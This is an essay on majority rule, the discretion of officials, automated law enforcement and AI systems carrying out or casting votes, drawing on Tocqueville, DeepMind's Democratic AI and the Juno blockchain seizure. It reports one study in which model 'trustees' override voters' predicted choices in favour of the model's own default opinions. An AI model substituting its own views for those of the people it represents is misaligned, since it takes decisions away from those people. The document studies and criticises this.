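In a chapter reproduced on the website Owl Eyes, Tocqueville argues that weak central administration softened the majority's power in the United States. The majority controlled the central government, which made the laws, but had to rely on town and county officials to carry them out, and often couldn't control those officials. He called the towns and counties "concealed break-waters" against popular feeling. He thought that even if the majority passed an oppressive law, the way officials carried it out would still give people some protection.

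Tocqueville expected freedom to disappear if a government could both give orders and carry them out down to the last detail. He thought a democratic republic that inherited a centralised administration from a monarch would be the worst case, more oppressive than any monarchy then in Europe.

Suppose an expulsion needs the cooperation of ten officials, and each has a one in ten chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all ten cooperate only 35% of the time. If they all follow the same chief, all ten cooperate closer to 90% of the time. Ten copies of the same AI model, with the same instructions and information, would probably all make the same choice, so ten copies would offer little more protection than one.

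Caplan wants officials to ignore mistaken voters where they can. He suggests that a politician who could get away with an amnesty for undocumented immigrants should grant one. He thinks the US Supreme Court has the most freedom to ignore voters, because its judges serve for life, and he praises the early twentieth-century judges who struck down economic regulations. But officials who can correct voters' mistakes can also impose their own, and Levitsky and Ziblatt object to the rulings Caplan praises.

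Ordinary people can refuse to cooperate too. A paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute imagines a government that tells private employers to fire anyone who opposes its decrees, which no legislature has approved. The danger depends largely on whether employers resist and whether they expect their peers to approve. If AI agents did the hiring and firing, the danger would depend on how developers had built them. The paper recommends agents that can work out what a democratic community treats as wrong and help to punish it, for instance by refusing to trade with a firm that ignores court orders. But an agent that learns from what a community punishes might also learn to shun people the community dislikes, which is the kind of social pressure that worried Mill.

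### Perfect enforcement

Exact enforcement can also change what a law does. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they measured a driver's speed continuously on an ordinary commute. An automated system could have issued more than 500 speeding tickets in a one-hour trip, which at $100 each would have cost the driver over $50,000. There were never more than two police cars on the route on a given day, and often there were none. The legislators who set speed limits and fines presumably never intended such penalties, because they assumed that the police would miss most offences and let many others go.

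Software can also miss circumstances that a police officer would notice. A driver may have a legal defence for speeding if a passenger urgently needs a hospital. A robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow might record that it stopped because its wheels had stopped turning.

Hartzog and colleagues propose that whenever a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should keep or add human work at another. If cameras monitor for violations, a person should review what they flag. If software decides who is guilty, a person should check the decision, and if it also imposes the penalty, a person should hear appeals. Part of the purpose is to slow the system down.

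Legislators could instead rewrite the law to suit exact enforcement, with higher speed limits or much smaller fines. They would probably do so quickly for speeding, because most voters drive. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that nothing gets a bad law repealed as effectively as enforcing it strictly. But strict enforcement leads to repeal only if the law hurts people with enough votes to repeal it. If a town bans a garment that only one religion requires, enforcing the ban strictly doesn't burden the majority, so it gives them no reason to repeal it.

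Guenther's *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* examines a more ambitious hope, that AI could make laws so precise that every case had one correct answer, and could prevent people from breaking them. Preventing every violation would remove a common way of challenging unjust laws. In 1960, black students sat down at whites-only lunch counters in the American South, and many went to jail for it. Their protest would have been much harder if the doors had not opened for them.

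### Discretion in the service of prejudice

Human discretion has often made things worse for minorities. Tocqueville recorded a conversation about free black men in Pennsylvania, who had a legal right to vote but stayed away from the polls because they feared violence. A local man told him that the majority was strongly prejudiced against them and that the magistrates could not protect their rights. Reliance on local officials, which might weaken an oppressive law, had in this case weakened a law that protected a minority.

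In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Eisenhower had to send the army to get them in. For decades, Southern officials decided who passed the literacy tests for voting, and they failed educated black applicants while passing white applicants who could barely read.

A machine that marked those tests exactly would have stopped that abuse. The tests would still have been unfair, since the same states had given black children much worse schools. But many white people would also have lost the vote, which would have given the majority a reason to abolish the tests.

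Discretion therefore helps a minority only if officials resist harmful orders more than protective ones. This seems least likely where officials share the majority's prejudices or depend on its votes. The Swiss councils had limited discretion when they became more generous to immigrants, because they had to give reasons for their decisions and courts could overturn them.

### Instructions that contradict each other

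The majority's wishes may be inconsistent, so even a perfectly obedient machine may be unable to carry them all out. Suppose a government's budget is balanced, and three voters decide whether to raise taxes, whether to raise spending by the same amount, and whether to keep the budget balanced. The budget will stay balanced only if taxes and spending both rise or neither does.

| Voter | Raise taxes | Raise spending | Keep the budget balanced |
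|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |

Each voter's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers are not, so nobody can carry out all of them. This is called the discursive dilemma. Unlike in Anscombe's paradox, every voter is on the winning side of two of the three issues.

A machine has to overrule at least one majority. If it lets the budget go into deficit, it carries out voter 3's programme. If it holds down spending, it carries out voter 2's, and if it raises taxes, it carries out voter 1's. The votes give no reason to choose one of these over the others. The result can depend on the order of decisions. A machine that decides on taxes and spending first will run a deficit, while one that decides on spending and the balanced budget first will raise taxes. The three could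 vote again on complete programmes, but each might vote for their own.

In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule can always give complete and consistent answers on connected propositions, such as "A", "B" and "A and B", if it counts every voter equally and decides each proposition by the same test. Legislatures face the same difficulty, but they have to resolve it in public, and voters can blame them for the choice. An engineer building a machine might settle it with a line of code that few people ever see.

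### An AI system trained to win votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system trained at the AI company DeepMind to do what most people would vote for. The experiment predates ChatGPT and used a simple game with real money. In each of ten rounds, four players chose how many of their coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the system decided how to divide it. In most versions, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received fewer, sometimes only 2 each.

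The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained the system to win those players' votes. The scheme it found paid players mainly according to the share of their own coins they contributed, and gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. In tests with new human players, the scheme won 66.2% of votes against equal shares and 60.8% against a scheme that paid people in proportion to their contributions.

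They also trained a second version on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. When players had unequal amounts, this version paid the three poorer players and neglected the richest, who was always outnumbered. Real people in the richest player's position soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share.

Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute them all. The fund grows to 25.6, and if the three poorer players take everything, they get about 8.5 each. If the richest player then stops contributing, the fund grows to only 9.6, and the poorer players get 3.2 each. Of the 736 people who took part in this comparison, 57.2% preferred the version trained on human behaviour. When all four players started with the same amount, the two versions did about equally well.

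The majority gave up a scheme that exploited the richest player because it needed that player's coins. Most persistent minorities have no such power. If the town closes the chapel, its worshippers have nothing comparable to withhold, and people who depend on the majority for work or housing have even less. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries that AI could weaken this protection for nearly everyone, because powerful people would have less reason to respect voters whose labour they no longer needed.

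### Delegates and trustees

AI systems could also act earlier in the process, by casting people's votes for them. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), Schneier imagined a device that continually votes on its owner's behalf, based on their views. It could convey details that a ballot leaves out, such as which issues matter most to that person. Schneier warned against simply letting such systems determine what to do, because democracy needs people to deliberate.

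The device could act as a delegate, which does what the person says, or as a trustee, which does what it judges best for them. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two using 100 fictional American voters whose biographies GPT-4o wrote. In the delegate test, a model predicted how each person would vote. In the trustee test, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes or a no, in the short and long term, and voted for the better result. The table shows the percentage of votes in favour of each of four policies, first from the delegate and then from a trustee that gave most weight to the long term.

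| Policy | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict carbon emissions (experts largely agree) | 68 → 98 | 79 → 100 | 75 → 100 | 77 → 100 |
| Raise tariffs on most imports (economists largely disagree with this) | 63 → 99 | 57 → 91 | 60 → 56 | 64 → 3 |
| Increase immigration (contested) | 59 → 77 | 46 → 92 | 66 → 98 | 64 → 100 |
| Consider race and gender in hiring and admissions (contested) | 70 → 60 | 57 → 26 | 63 → 89 | 56 → 95 |

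All the trustees moved towards the experts' view on carbon emissions and genetically modified food. This is the best argument for a trustee, since a delegate repeats voters' shared mistakes, much as a sycophantic chatbot does.

Tariffs are an exception. Both Claude trustees moved away from the economists' consensus, to 99% and 91% in favour of higher tariffs, although both models opposed them when asked for their own view. Perhaps considering one voter at a time makes the job that a tariff protects easier to see than the small price rises it causes for everyone. GPT-4o hardly moved. GPT-4o mini moved sharply towards the consensus, but its answers changed with the wording of the question, so its 3% is not very reliable.

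A more serious problem is that on most of the contested policies, trustees moved towards the model's default opinion, and the votes of Republican and lower-income voters changed most. The same 100 people would reject the policy on race and gender in hiring by 74 to 26 with Claude Haiku as their trustee and approve it by 95 to 5 with GPT-4o mini, so the result would depend more on which company they chose than on their own views.

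A trustee can therefore replace the voters' shared errors with one model's errors, which everyone who uses it would share. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustees could concentrate power in the companies that supply them. They also acknowledge that because the voters were fictional, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted real votes or the trustees served real interests. The models are also old, so these shifts may go in a different direction in current systems.

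### Votes carried out by software

A few groups already let software carry out their votes. A blockchain is a record of who owns what, with copies on many computers. On some blockchains, token owners can vote to change the software, and so change the record, without going through a court or a bank.

In 2022, voters on the Juno blockchain used this power to take about three million tokens, worth about $36 million, from one holder. When Juno started, its developers gave free tokens to holders of another digital currency, up to a limit for each account. The holder who lost his tokens, a Japanese investor named Takumi Asano, had received them through about 50 accounts and later combined them. Other holders first accused Asano of evading the limit. According to Blockworks' *Juno's DAO Votes To Confiscate $35M in Tokens From Whale*, they later settled on a different reason for taking the tokens,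 that the accounts belonged to an exchange business, which had never been eligible.

In a non-binding vote in March, 40.85% favoured taking the tokens, 37.35% opposed it and the rest abstained, according to CoinDesk (2022). Asano's side proposed splitting the tokens and then offered to distribute them to its clients after an independent audit, but voters overwhelmingly rejected both. In April, 71.23% approved Juno's *Unity Proposal* (2022), and a software upgrade on 4 May took the tokens.

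These percentages are shares of tokens, not people, so Juno's system violates anonymity and is not majority rule as defined here. The seized tokens also carried votes, and reducing the holder's voting power was a stated purpose of the proposal. The winners therefore made it harder for the loser to reverse the decision later.

The upgrade didn't do what the voters had approved. A developer had copied the wrong string of characters, so the tokens went to an address that nobody could use. Daniel Hwang was one of the people whose computers ran the upgrade. In PYMNTS's *Cut-And-Paste Error Destroys $36M in Crypto, Eroding Trust in Blockchain*, he blames this group more than the developer, because they should have checked the code. They could have refused to install it, as a town official could refuse an order, but apparently none of them noticed the mistake. Five days later, 97.47% approved Juno's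 *Vertias Proposal Upgrade* (2022), which moved the tokens to the right place.

Solend, a lending service on another blockchain, reversed itself even faster. One user had borrowed so much that a fall in prices threatened the whole service. Nelson's *Solana DeFi platform votes to control whale account via emergency powers* (2022) reports that in June 2022, 97.5% voted to let Solend's developers temporarily take over that user's account. Votes in favour came to only 1.13% of the possible total, just above the required 1%, and would have fallen short without one voter. A day later, a second vote cancelled the takeover with 99.8% in favour. Voting power depended on wealth here too. According to Fortune's *Solana DeFi platform Solend votes to reverse emergency powers to take over* (2022), one account spent $700,000 on extra voting power and ended up with 90% of the votes.

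### What to tell the machine

Designers could tell such a system to simply obey the majority, to obey it within a fixed list of rights, to do what voters would want if they knew more, or to avoid doing anything voters couldn't later undo. The table applies these instructions to two votes from earlier. In the first, 600 residents vote to close the chapel of the other 400. In the second, the town rejects a levee 900 to 100 because of a wrong flood map.

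| Instruction | The chapel | The levee |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Closes it | Doesn't build it |
| Obey within fixed rights | Leaves it open if the list protects worship | Doesn't build it |
| Follow better-informed wishes | Depends on why people want it closed | Builds it if the machine knows the map is wrong |
| Keep decisions reversible | Closes it but doesn't demolish it | Doesn't build it, but voters can change their minds before a flood |

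A machine that simply obeys the majority prevents neither the oppression of minorities nor the errors that voters share. It does keep the voters in charge, whereas every other instruction gives some power to whoever writes the list of rights, estimates what voters would want if they were better informed, or decides what counts as reversible. It also works as well as majority rule does on ordinary questions, such as the route of a bus.

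Fixed rights could protect a minority more reliably in a machine than in a constitution. Chilton and Versteeg found that written rights often fail because governments ignore them, and political pressure would not stop a well-built machine from applying them. But its owners could still change the list of rights, and a short list can't cover every case. Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy some of the town's land for a mosque. If everyone votes on the sale, the mosque probably won't get built. A rule that protects worship might not cover the sale of land, so someone would have to interpret it. A list of rights also wouldn't correct errors that voters share, such as the one in the flood map.

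The idea of following better-informed wishes comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it extrapolated volition in 2004. As Fulay and colleagues summarise it, an AI system would act on the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational, and had more time to deliberate. This addresses shared mistakes. If the town wants the chapel closed only because of a false rumour about disease, a machine following this instruction would leave it open.

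Extrapolating people's wishes does less to prevent oppression, because people who understand the facts may still want their neighbours' land. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by proposing that the system act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree, and that it need less agreement to block an action than to start one. The 400 worshippers could then probably save their chapel. But the rule, like a supermajority threshold, could also block changes that another minority needs.

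Checking the machine's answer is harder than recounting ballots, because nobody can observe what voters would have wanted after years of reflection. The trustees in Fulay and colleagues' experiment, a crude attempt at something similar, gave opposite answers about the same people. Deliberative polls offer a partial check, but they last only a few days.

Making decisions reversible works best against mistakes, because voters can correct a decision once they discover the error. It helps much less against a majority that knows what it is doing. The worshippers could appeal for their chapel every year and lose by 600 to 400 each time. Many decisions also can't be fully reversed. After an expulsion, the town could give people back their homes but not the years they spent elsewhere, and a refusal to build a levee can't be undone once the flood comes. A waiting period before any drastic action would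 give voters time to reconsider but also delay decisions that protect people.

Designers can combine these instructions. For example, a machine might obey ordinary votes, refuse to violate listed rights and wait a year before doing anything permanent. That would save the chapel and give the town a chance to correct its map. It would not help a minority that keeps losing votes when the results violate no rights and don't stem from voters' mistakes. That group would need a different voting rule, such as Perpetual PAV, which the machine would carry out just as exactly.

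### How AI companies use public input

AI companies already make choices of this kind when they decide how their models should behave, and several have asked the public for help. In 2023, OpenAI gave grants to ten teams to test ways of collecting people's views on how AI systems should behave. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. Meta used deliberative polls to help write rules on bullying and harassment in virtual reality.

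*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects that use language models to collect or combine people's opinions. The projects differ in how they treat minorities. In one, Generative Social Choice, GPT-4 wrote statements summarizing participants' views on how chatbots should adapt to their users. The method aimed to give every large enough group with similar views a statement it supported. Another project built policies from the statements that caused the least disagreement. That may produce sensible compromises, but a demand that matters only to a minority and annoys everyone else would be excluded early.

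Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that where people disagree deeply and have unequal power, fair and transparent procedures allow them to accept the result, and a model's summary or prediction can't replace those procedures. They see more promise in using models to help citizens find information, organise and hold officials to account.

The public still has little control over the companies' main decisions. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the public could have a say in whether to build a system at all, what data to train it on and what goals to give it. They write that a small number of people usually make these choices now. In most public-input projects, the company also chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer.

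Choosing a model's values by majority vote would bring back the problems of majority rule. Masley notes that more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and is glad that the main AI models don't share this favourable view. But if the public doesn't choose a model's values, the company's staff usually do, and they are a much smaller and less varied group.

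In 2019 Google set up a board of outside advisers, who had no power to block a product. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked on the plan for two years. In an interview that Masley quotes, he said critics objected to one conservative member's remarks about gay and transgender people and campaigned for the other members to resign. The board collapsed within about a week.
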